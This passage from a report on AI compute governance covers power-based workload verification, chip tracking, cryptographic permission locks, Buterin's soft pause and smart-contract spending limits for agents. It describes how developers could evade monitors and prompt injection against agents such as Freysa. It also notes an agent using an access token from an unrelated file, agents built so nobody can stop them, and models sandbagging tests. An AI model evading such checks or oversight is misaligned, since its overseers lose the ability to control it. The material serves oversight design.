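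The verifier can also compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, and count only the hours that match. In *synchronous* training, many chips compute and then exchange results in step, which tends to make their power use rise and fall together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips could detect such training hidden in declared inference. Over a long run, the test caught most of the hidden training within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200.

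This research is still at the prototype stage. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods against developers who disguise their work, and that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Scher and Thiergart think a government could tolerate slowing its training by 20% to make it look like inference. They suggest that an inspector read the code of an approved job once, while recording its power use, and then watch for departures from that baseline. The developer would have to grant access to the code again whenever its software changed substantially.

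As with any meter, inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and generators. The most precise version needs one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

A counter sealed in with the chip would avoid much of this guesswork. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which monitors all the data going in and out. The second processors on many chips could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. They could also sign a statement that no run on a particular set of chips had exceeded a limit.

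This design has several unsolved technical problems. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware like this could work between rival states. The experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Work that never ran

A developer can also free up chips for secret work by exaggerating its declared work. Suppose it runs a job that takes 100,000 chip-hours and claims to have run it ten times. Every sample the verifier re-runs will match, because the job is real. The nine false runs would account for 900,000 chip-hours, or 12.5% of the month's total at the example site, which the developer can use for something else.

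Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier look for duplicate or nearly identical jobs and accept only a few of them, because a sensible developer saves its results and has little reason to repeat a computation.

Another trick is to declare a program full of calculations that don't affect the result, and then skip them. To detect this, the verifier could examine the code with a compiler and an AI model, and check whether the trained model performs as well as expected from its declared computing. A developer might instead declare inference with a large model whose answers a smaller one can predict. To expose this, the verifier would ask for the large model's intermediate values as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues consider the padded program the hardest of these tricks to detect.

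Honest training can involve repeated work too. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that counts as 10²⁵ operations although the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier allows for the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a developer who avoids the repetition can secretly use that many for something else. Otherwise, an honest developer can't explain a third of what its chips did. An agreement could ban this repetition, but training would become much less efficient.

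### Keeping the gaps apart

Unexplained chip-hours are most dangerous when a developer can pool them. The 5% gap at the example site equals 500 chips running all the time. To train one large model on the gaps at 20 sites, the developer would have to coordinate chips across the sites and move a great deal of data between them.

Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit this by dividing chips into groups, called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. They use the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights, and pods of 128 H100 chips.

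In the usual method of large-scale training, each pod works on different data and calculates how every weight should change, and then the pods average their results. With two bytes per weight, every 6.2 seconds each pod sends about 810 gigabytes and receives the same amount, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

Inference needs far less communication between pods than training, because the data going in and out is text. A pod that reads 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token, receives only 85 kilobytes a second. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

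Newer training methods reduce the difference. Pods can compress their results a hundredfold and exchange them a hundredth as often, which would lower the requirement to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for inference but would make training with these methods about 100 times too slow. They also consider splitting the model's layers between pods, but under the limit, training would then process only 12.5 tokens a second, compared with about 2.6 million when Meta trained Llama.

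If the limit holds, the verifier can worry less about small gaps. One pod of 128 chips running at 40% utilisation for a year delivers 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of the European threshold. Even at full speed, it would deliver only 4 × 10²⁴. A developer could still secretly train many smaller models, one per pod, but could not efficiently combine the pods to train a large one.

The limit creates practical problems. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow a burst of fast transfer, perhaps every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. Developers may also come to use most of their computing power to generate training text for other models, work that needs little communication between pods.

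The figures are only illustrative, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could introduce such a system within two years. It would need modified network equipment, inspections and cameras to ensure nobody added a faster cable. The inspectors would not have to see any code.

### Hashing everything that goes in and out

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to monitor a site's connection to the outside world. A secret training run is of little use to a developer if the results can't leave the building. Their design records all the data that enters or leaves without showing it to the verifier:

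1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a monitoring device. The device standardises the timing of messages and the parts of their format that could carry hidden information.
2. The device hashes the contents of the messages and sends the hashes to the verifier, who stores them with the time.
3. The developer keeps a full copy of the messages, including its customers' prompts and the model's answers.
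4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the developer sends the original data to a secure facility, which runs the declared model again and checks that the output produces the same hash. The verifier learns the result but doesn't see the data.

One hash can cover many messages. Suppose each hash covers 150 one-token messages, and the model gives a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the developer must supply both prompts to answer a challenge. Covering more messages with each hash reduces storage but increases the computing needed to check a hash. If a single hash covered a month's traffic, the facility would have to repeat the whole month's work to check it.

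Hashing tokens in groups also protects customers' privacy, because a single token would be easy to guess from its hash by trying all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per hash.

The developer and the verifier don't have to trust the same processor. The hashes travel to the verifier through an optical fibre with a splitter, a passive component that gives the developer a copy of the signal. The developer can use this copy to confirm that the device sends only hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

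If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier that makes 3,200 challenges has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records doesn't matter, so a site with ten times the traffic needs no more challenges.

But 0.1% of a month's traffic is about 43 minutes' worth. If only one record in a million is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 0.3% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 3.2 million challenges to bring that chance back to 96%.

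Storage would be affordable even in an extreme case. If 100,000 chips produced 200 million tokens a second, with every token in its own message, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables, so someone has to guard against other connections, including radio signals. It also assumes that the secure facility can reproduce the model's answers exactly or very nearly. Any tolerance for small differences leaves room to hide information in the answers, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the largest remaining weakness.

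The device doesn't directly prevent a secret job from running inside the data centre. A developer could train a model there and wait for a chance to remove it, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend monitoring the chips' activity as well. They leave it to other methods to detect hidden sites and check whether declared work follows the rules.

Cankaya and colleagues describe the design as "conceptual for now". Its main components, including devices that stock exchanges use to record trades, are already in commercial use, but nobody has tested the complete system. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

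### Hidden sites

Neither these methods nor a ledger can reveal a data centre that its owner never declared. To find one, the verifier has to look for other evidence, starting with the supply of chips.

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, instead of searching for buildings. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out.

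Baker and colleagues propose recording each chip's owner and location from the factory until its destruction, and inspecting a random sample. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the recorded chips have gone missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors can only sample chips that are in the record, so the record has to begin at the factory, and somebody has to trace the chips that companies have already sold.

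Losing track of even a small share of chips would matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If 1% of the lower figure went missing, those 15,000 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40% utilisation, nearly twice the Californian threshold.

Electricity records might help to find chips that the supply records miss. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how far a country's grid data could limit undeclared training, but leaves out sites that generate their own power. Satellites can be used to look for large buildings and waste heat, but Baker and colleagues warn that a data centre would be hard to find this way if it were underground, underwater or disguised as another kind of building.

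Intelligence agencies can search without the suspected country's permission, though other countries may find it hard to check what the agencies report. Whistleblowers are another existing source of evidence. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, chip suppliers and maintenance staff as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

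If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. But real colleagues influence one another, and a government would choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible.

A government could also watch its employees' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that staff regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so their employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could also compare the official declarations with what they know of their own work. Even someone who didn't know about the violation might notice a false declaration this way.

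This protection may weaken as AI systems do more of the research and engineering, because fewer people will need to know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as the managers who order the work and the staff who build and maintain the data centre.

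## Chips that run only with published permission

Compute accounting can expose a forbidden job only after it has started. Hardware could prevent the job if every AI chip needed a steady supply of cryptographic permissions and slowed or stopped when they ran out. Whoever issued the permissions would then ration computing as well as record it.

Manufacturers already sell something similar. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) cites Intel On Demand and IBM's capacity on demand, which unlock capabilities already built into a customer's hardware.

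An ordinary remote off-switch works only if a "stop" message reaches the chip, so an operator or an AI running on the chip could defeat it by cutting the network connection. A chip that needs permissions to keep running stops by default when new ones don't arrive, and cutting the connection would block them.

### Three ways to supply permission

Several designs are called crypto-fed computation. In each, a counter inside the chip tracks how many operations the chip may still perform. A chip like those in the 10,000-chip example performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If one permission covers 10¹⁸ operations, it lasts about 42 minutes, and the chip needs about 35 a day. The controller, which supplies the permissions, might be a company's security team, a regulator or a treaty body.

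One design uses a token called COMPUTE on an existing blockchain. The chip has its own wallet, and only the chip holds the private key. Before each batch of 10¹⁸ operations, the chip "burns" a token by sending it to an address that nobody can spend from. The controller deposits 35 tokens a day. If the deposits stop, the chip soon runs out of tokens and stops computing. Anyone can see on the ledger how many tokens the wallet has received and burned, and so how much computing the chip was permitted to do, but not what it computed.

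The design's weak point is that the chip has to verify that the burn reached the blockchain, but the operator controls the cable between the chip and the network. The operator could intercept the transaction, send back a fake confirmation, and use the chip while keeping the token. The chip could check the blockchain's consensus itself, but its software would then have to keep up with changes in the nodes and their rules.

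Another design pairs the chip with a separate device that approves its computation. Each has a private key that nobody else can read, and each stores the other's public key. The chip signs a request to run 10¹⁸ operations, and the device signs a reply that grants or refuses it. One device can serve many chips. The chip has to verify the signature and check that the reply answers its latest request, or the operator could reuse an old approval. Whoever controls the device learns how much computation each chip uses and when, but outsiders learn nothing unless the controller publishes the log. The weak point is the chip's communication software, which is fairly complex and would have to resist tampering by the operator.

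A fixed stock of single-use keys can control a chip without a blockchain or signatures. The chip's maker chooses a long string of text and a large set of random numbers, joins each number to the text and hashes the result. The maker builds the text and the hashes into the chip and gives the numbers, which are the keys, to the controller. To run another 10¹⁸ operations, the chip needs a key that produces one of its unused hashes. It checks the match and permanently erases that hash. A five-year supply is about 64,000 keys, and their hashes take up about 2 megabytes.

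Outsiders learn nothing from this exchange by default. But if the maker published the hashes and the controller published each key on release, anyone could count the keys and confirm that they were genuine. The main drawback is that the chip has a fixed lifetime supply of keys and stops working permanently when they run out. Anyone who stole the controller's stock of keys could also run the chips without permission, but only until those keys ran out.

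The three designs also work in combination:

1. The chip burns a token.
2. It sends the controller's device a signed request that includes a hash of the burn transaction.
3. The device looks for that transaction on the blockchain.
4. If the transaction is there, the device replies with enough single-use keys for the computing that the token covers.

A fake confirmation no longer works, because the chip waits for keys and the device handles the blockchain. The blockchain lets anyone monitor how much computing the controller allows without giving them any power over the chips. If the controller is also the only monitor, it can keep its own records without a blockchain.

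None of these designs controls what the chip computes. An operator could also request more permissions than a job needs and save the extras for a secret job, so permissions would need an expiry date.

Cryptographers have studied a related idea, the k-time program, which a user can run only k times. For example, a company could sell a trained model that stops working after 1,000 uses. Software alone can't enforce this, because a customer could copy the program before the first use and start again from the copy. The program has to depend on something physical that nobody can copy. One proposal uses specially made polymers. A permission lock differs from a k-time program because it limits a machine, whatever program the machine runs.

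### The same signature for every chip

A controller that gives each chip permission separately can favour some owners over others. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed a "soft pause" that would remove this choice. Buterin would rely first on legal liability for harm done with AI, and turn to the pause only if that seemed too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

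Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets the chip run only if it receives three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. If any of them withheld its signature, the chips would stop when that week's permission expired. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to them.

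The signed message might contain only permission for AI chips to run in week 34. Because it isn't tied to a particular chip, signatures that work on one chip work on all of them. A pause still might not stop every chip, because the three bodies could announce it and secretly send the signatures to a favoured army, which would have no reason to share them.

Buterin suggests an optional rule that closes this gap. The chip would also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. The army's chips would then reject secret signatures. If the bodies published the signatures to keep the army's chips running, everyone else could copy them and restart their own. Buterin cares about this because militaries seem the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

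The same rule makes it impossible to stop a single offender. If one company in a thousand trains a forbidden model, the three bodies can stop all thousand or none. The soft pause is therefore suited to emergencies and would be a poor way to enforce everyday rules. With COMPUTE tokens, by contrast, a controller can cut off a single wallet, but can also keep supplying tokens to one it favours.

The publication rule works only if a chip can recognise the real blockchain. A government that controlled enough nodes could create a false branch and post signatures there, where nobody else would see them.

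The chips must also reject old signatures. The usual method, in which each chip supplies a fresh random number, would produce a reply that worked on only that chip, so the chips would need a reliable internal clock instead. If they rejected only signatures they had already used, a company could leave spare chips in a warehouse for 50 weeks and save the signatures published in that time. When a pause began, it could feed the saved signatures to the chips one by one and keep computing for nearly a year.

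### Locks with changeable rules

The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues designed to count a chip's operations could also enforce rules by having its second processor, the "guarantee processor", block jobs that broke them. For example, it could require an unexpired licence for jobs above a certain size, or halt training if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also encrypt a finished model so only approved chips could run it.

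The power to set these rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The processor could also stop the chip unless it installed firmware updates regularly, such as every three months, so that new rules and security fixes reached every device. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They concede that the ability tests are a hard problem, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

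Ansari describes another design, by James Petrie, that spreads the lock across the chip. Around 10,000 small security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry, and each must regularly receive a new signed licence. If a block's licence runs out, the block causes faults that make the chip useless. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million in total, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for good defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check.

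States could also use such chips to require one another's approval before a large training run. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Ansari sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware into four levels of feasibility, from deployable now to speculative, and rates this multi-party signing as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would sign, how the signers would protect their keys, how much delay their approval would add, or what would happen if one of them didn't respond. Hardware off-switches rank one level higher, as technically plausible, but they also lack a working prototype.

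### Chip laws and products in 2026

The American measures under discussion in 2026 mostly concern where chips are and who uses them. The Chip Security Act aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips, especially to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Either a signal that verifies a chip's location or periodic audits of the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a buyer could move evidence before the inspectors arrived. In mid-November, Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

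The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

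Ansari cites an estimate that a system that locates chips by signal delays would cost less than $1 million over several years and need a few dozen trusted servers. Region locking would build on such a system by making chips stop working whenever they couldn't confirm their location.

Other measures depend on people to carry them out. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports a temporary rule, announced in November 2026, that limits foreign countries' use of advanced chips through data centres elsewhere. Schilling's *KI-Chip-Exporte* reports that Nvidia itself wants tighter control over where its chips go and who reaches them through the cloud. James's (2026) *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a July proposal covering models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security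 could order a slowdown or complete shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The proposal would apply to models and would not limit what the chips themselves can run.

Current chips contain some of the parts for a permission lock. The H100 has a secret key fused in at the factory, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and counts its own operations. However, Ansari notes that the counters are meant for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they would offer little protection against a hostile owner. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed licensing GPUs and slowing each one to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires, so a one-day job would take 100 days.

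### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls the permissions could use them to extort money, suppress a rival's research or shut down another country's data centres. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. The few states that produce advanced chips, chiefly the United States, would hold this power at first, and importing countries would resist it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent but can't switch them off.

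Sharing the keys among several parties makes abuse harder, and the soft pause makes it impossible to target one country or company. Petrie and colleagues also consider a list of workloads that the chips would always allow, whatever the keyholders later decided. Anyone who could force a malicious firmware update onto the chips might still be able to rewrite the rules.

Adding signers also makes accidental stoppages more likely. Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies independently signs on time in 99% of weeks. The chance that all three do so every week for a year is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%, so the world's industrial AI chips would probably stop by mistake at least once a year. If any two signatures were enough, the yearly risk would fall to about 1.5%, but two bodies, rather than one, would have to refuse to sign to stop the chips in an emergency. Signatures that lasted a month would give a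 late signer time to recover, but could delay an emergency stop by up to a month.

### Chips that escape the lock

A lock has no effect on chips already sold. If every new chip had a lock and the world's AI computing power doubled each year, unlocked chips would still supply half of that power after one year and an eighth after three. Even a pause that stopped every locked chip would not cover 90% of computing power until about 3.3 years after the locks were introduced, or 99% until about 6.6 years.

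Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, and that wide adoption would take another 4 years. The chip industry is now concentrated, which would help governments impose such a lock, but Ansari thinks this concentration could fade between about 2032 and 2036.

Given a choice, few customers would buy a chip that costs more and gives outsiders control over it. Governments could attract some of them by subsidising computing on locked chips, or could make locks a condition of export licences. But compulsory locks could well lead a rival country to develop its own chips faster, as very strict export controls do in a game-theory model that Ansari cites.

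A chip may also have a lock that doesn't work. A government could take apart and modify a few chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be too expensive. Ansari considers a back door added in the supply chain more dangerous, because it could affect an entire production run. Petrie and colleagues propose making the design open source and having all parties monitor the supply chain. Ansari argues that the lock doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it costs commercial users more than complying does and tampering by a government leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

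### When algorithms need less computing

Better algorithms would weaken a cap on computing power even if every lock worked. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, they would offset a 90% reduction in computing power in about 2.1 years and a 99% reduction in about 4.2. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need computing power for their experiments.

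This matters less for a short pause than for a permanent limit. Buterin calls the pause a temporary stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do today's supercomputer tasks within about five years. In the meantime, having 10 to 100 times less computing power could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast conflict with the people trying to stop it.

Licences for large training runs could also miss fine-tuning. Ansari notes that it usually takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, so a developer could improve an existing model without coming near the limit. A lower limit would catch more of this work but would also affect more ordinary users. *Keep the Future Human* warns that as hardware gets faster, even a fixed limit would apply to ever smaller clusters and eventually to single GPUs.

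## Smart contracts that hold an agent's money

A permission lock on chips would take years to develop and spread, but anyone can already put one on an agent's money with a smart contract. The contract lets an owner give an agent a budget without giving it access to the whole account.

An ordinary Ethereum account can't restrict an agent's payments, because it has one private key and whoever holds that key can move everything in the account. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) calls this arrangement "a poor fit for autonomous agents". A smart-contract wallet has two kinds of key. The owner uses one to set the rules, and the agent uses the other, which can only request payments that fit them.

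### From deposit to payment

Suppose a company wants its agent to rent computing power from two approved sellers, A and B, and spend no more than $500 a day.

1. The company creates the contract and deposits $5,000 in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar.
2. The agent's software generates a pair of keys. The company registers the public key with the contract and sets the rules: at most $500 in any 24 hours, payments to A and B only, and expiry after 30 days.
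3. To rent a server, the agent signs a request to pay seller A $120. The request has a serial number, so nobody can submit it twice.
4. The blockchain's nodes run the contract. It checks the signature, the expiry date, the recipient and the serial number, then adds $120 to what the agent has spent in the past 24 hours.
5. If every check passes and the total is no more than $500, the contract pays seller A. Otherwise no money moves.
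6. The company can use the owner's key at any time to cancel the agent's key, change the rules or withdraw the deposit.

Engineers call a restricted, temporary key like the agent's a session key. The stablecoin keeps the dollar limit simple. If the wallet held ether, Ethereum's own currency, the contract would need a price from an oracle to calculate how much ether was worth $500 that day.

### A ceiling of $1,500

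If the agent starts misusing the money and the company cancels its key within three days, the most it can have spent is 3 × $500, or $1,500. In general,

maximum loss = the smaller of the deposit and (daily cap × days until cancellation or expiry)

If nobody noticed the misuse, the $5,000 deposit would run out after ten days. If the company kept topping up the deposit, the 30-day expiry would still limit the loss to $15,000. These figures hold however clever the agent is, provided the contract's code has no flaws and the blockchain is secure.

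They also depend on how the contract counts a day. Some contracts might reset the total at midnight instead of looking back 24 hours. Misuse that began at 11 p.m. on Monday and ended at 11 p.m. on Thursday would then fall on four calendar days, and the agent could spend $2,000.

Someone who stole the agent's key couldn't send the money to their own account, because the contract pays only A and B. The thief could still use the money to rent servers. At $2 per chip-hour, $500 a day pays for about ten chips running continuously, so the cap also limits how much computing the agent can buy through the wallet.

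Suppose the agent also has the password to the company's ordinary cloud account, which is billed monthly. If the account allows 1,000 chips at the same price, the agent can run up $48,000 a day, or $144,000 in the same three days. If the account has no limit, the loss is uncapped. The contract still works as before, but its records show only three days of permitted payments and none of the cloud charges.

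An agent's total spending limit is the sum of the limits on every account it can spend from, so a single unlimited account leaves it with no total limit. The owner may not know that the agent can reach such an account. At PocketOS, the coding agent found its access token in an unrelated file. The company in the example could ask the cloud provider to set a limit, which would restore the total limit without a blockchain, but the company would have to trust the provider to enforce it.

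Permitted payments can also add up to a forbidden one. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, express what a wallet should guarantee as a formal rule:

if P(a, t, s) = deny, then transaction t has no effect

Here a is the agent, s is the state of the blockchain at that moment, and P is the owner's policy. The state matters because a $120 payment may be within the limit at noon but over it by six. The rule has to hold even when the agent combines several transactions that the policy allows individually.

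The list of approved sellers could fail this test. If an approved seller refunds unused credit to any address the customer names, the agent can pay that seller $500, cancel the order and have the refund sent to a stranger. The survey lists agents exceeding their permissions as one of the main threats, and found no formal verification tools for the problem.

### Standards for wallets, payments and identities

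Account abstraction lets a contract serve as a user's account. The leading standard for it, ERC-4337, dates from 2021 and is still formally under review. Under this standard, the agent signs a request, and a service called a bundler collects many such requests and sends them to a shared contract, which runs each wallet's own checks before making the payment. ERC-4337 required no change to Ethereum itself, but using it costs more. In one measurement, creating a simple wallet took 381,489 units of gas, about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer.

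A newer standard, EIP-7702, lets an existing account run a contract's code. The standard is final, and Ethereum adopted it in its 2025 Pectra upgrade. The account's original private key can still move all its assets, so the owner has to keep that key away from the agent. Researchers have also found that combining EIP-7702 with the earlier standard allows attacks that neither allows alone.

A wallet also needs a way to pay sellers. The web's original rules included a code, 402, that meant "Payment Required", but small payments for web pages never caught on. Allen and colleagues explain that people found it too much trouble to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can make such decisions quickly under a policy that its owner has set. The x402 protocol, documented by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, revives the code for this purpose:

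1. The agent requests something from a website, such as a price feed.
2. The site replies with the price and instructions for paying.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin.
4. A service called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it.
5. The site delivers what the agent asked for.

Any limit on spending has to come from the wallet, because the protocol only moves the money. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, the user authorises purchases by signing a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. The seller or the payment company can check this mandate. AP2 works with bank cards as well as cryptocurrency.

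ERC-8004 helps the two sides of a deal find and assess each other. It defines three registries on Ethereum for agents' identities, customer feedback and the results of checks on agents' work. Anyone can register an agent, so an entry is weak evidence that a working agent exists. Gong cites two 2026 studies of the registries. One found that many entries were placeholders, and the other found that a small group of agents accounted for most of the detailed evidence.

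Of 13 standards that deal directly with AI agents, only 2 were final when Xia and colleagues surveyed them, although developers often use drafts. Allen and colleagues say that cryptocurrency still lacks significant traction in payments. They urge developers to measure whether it serves agents better than centralised payment services do, since developers have so far mostly shown that it can work.

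### A rule in code and a rule in a prompt

Instead of using the contract, the company could have put the $500 daily spending limit in the instructions to the agent's language model. A model usually follows such instructions, but it processes them as text, along with web pages and messages that may have been written to make it disregard the limit.

In Freysa, a 2024 game built around this weakness, players paid to send messages to an AI agent that had been told not to give away the pot of cryptocurrency it guarded. Hu and Rong (2026) note in *Sovereign Agents* that people could override the agent's decisions about the money only by persuading it. One player eventually persuaded it to pay out the pot. The organisers had designed the game to be winnable, but a company that protects its money with a prompt gives attackers the same opportunity.

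If a model has a 99.9% chance of resisting each attempt at persuasion, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be better. A contract applies the same check to every request. If Freysa's contract had limited payouts to 10% of the pot per day, the winning message would have released at most that amount that day.

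### What a contract cannot judge

A contract can limit how much a manipulated agent spends, but it can't detect the manipulation. If hidden text on a web page persuades the agent to rent servers it doesn't need, the agent will sign a valid request to pay seller A, and the request will pass all of the contract's checks.

According to Gong, a smart contract can enforce a spending limit, a settlement rule or a condition for releasing money from escrow. But it can't determine whether a malicious page manipulated the agent, whether a data service delivered anything useful, whether a purchase was what the owner wanted or whether a good reputation reflects good work.

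Escrow can settle some questions about whether work was delivered. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes one agent hiring another to perform a computation. The first agent deposits the payment in a contract, which releases the money when the second submits a valid proof that it has finished. This suits jobs whose completion can be proved without using too many resources, but it can't establish whether a market report was worth reading, because no such proof exists for that.

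Gong therefore recommends putting fixed limits, such as caps, approved sellers and expiry dates, as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the rest of the agent's software goes wrong. Gong would keep rules that need judgement outside the blockchain, where people and other programs can apply them. Rules on a blockchain are also rigid, expensive to run and often public, so a competitor could read the company's list of suppliers.

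Under this approach, the agent might buy data from a known seller without asking anyone. A new seller, an unusual amount or a change to the wallet's permissions would go to a person, and a serious anomaly would suspend the key. Gong would also have people review the agent's low-confidence decisions. Very high confidence in an unclear situation also deserves review, because an attacker may have manipulated the agent into appearing certain.

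The wallet's rules also need review after the agent is in use, because a new version of the model or one of its tools can change how the agent behaves. For example, a $500 cap that suited the old version may be too high for the new one.

### The same contract without an owner

Suppose the company sets up the wallet without an owner's key or an expiry date. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, which generated the agent's key and never reveals it. The daily cap and the list of sellers still apply, but nobody can cancel the key, withdraw the deposit or change the rules.

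The cap no longer limits the total loss, because the contract can run indefinitely. The deposit limits it only until the agent starts earning. If the agent sells a service for $300 a day and pays $50 a day for its server, it can keep running with $250 a day left over. Noticing misuse after three days would not change what the contract allows. Over a year, the agent could spend up to $182,500 if it earned enough. Mistakes in the rules would also be permanent. If both approved sellers went out of business, the money would stay in the contract forever.

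Some developers want this arrangement and call the agents "self-sovereign". Xu argues that agents need their own wallets because they have no legal identity with which to open a bank account. Card companies also charge a minimum fee of about $0.30, which is 300 times the price of a $0.001 model call. And once there are millions of agents, people can't approve each payment.

These are good reasons to let agents pay automatically, but agents can also do that from a wallet whose owner can cancel the key. Xu argues for going further because an agent that depends on a human sponsor remains a tool, and Xu wants agents to be economic "peers". That is a choice about what status machines should have, and the practical problems of payment don't settle it.

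### Why people build agents they can't control

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) asked people who build such agents why they do it. They interviewed 13 people, mostly developers, founders and researchers, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten recordings of public talks, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum. One researcher sorted the transcripts by theme, and the others reviewed the results.

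The main motive was distrust of people. Buyers of an agent's tokens worry that its founders will sell their own holdings and disappear, and one participant said this can't happen if only the agent holds the keys. Another said that people who deposit money with an agent need to know that nobody can hijack it, and saw trusted execution environments as the only solution. Participants also liked that anyone can check an agent's votes and payments on the blockchain.

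They disagreed about what counts as a decentralised agent. Some described a program that nobody can edit or stop after its launch. Another pointed out that the AI models don't run on a blockchain and that the agents mostly deal with people on centralised platforms. A game developer said that most agents would fail if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to models.

The participants had not fully foreseen many of the problems they ran into. In one case, attackers repeatedly posted about a token in an agent's Twitter feed until the agent's stored memory wrongly recorded that it owned the token. On another participant's app, agents published material that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it. A third participant said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't restart elsewhere.

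Hu and colleagues see a paradox in using secure hardware and a blockchain to protect an agent. These can guarantee that nobody has tampered with the agent, but its language model may still make things up, deceive people or be tricked. Users no longer have to trust an operator, but they have to trust the model, and the same protections keep people from correcting it.

The study is better evidence of what builders think than of how the agents perform. The sample was small, many participants came through referrals, and almost all of them worked in the field. People who had lost money to an agent might have given different answers.

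### Infrastructural sovereignty

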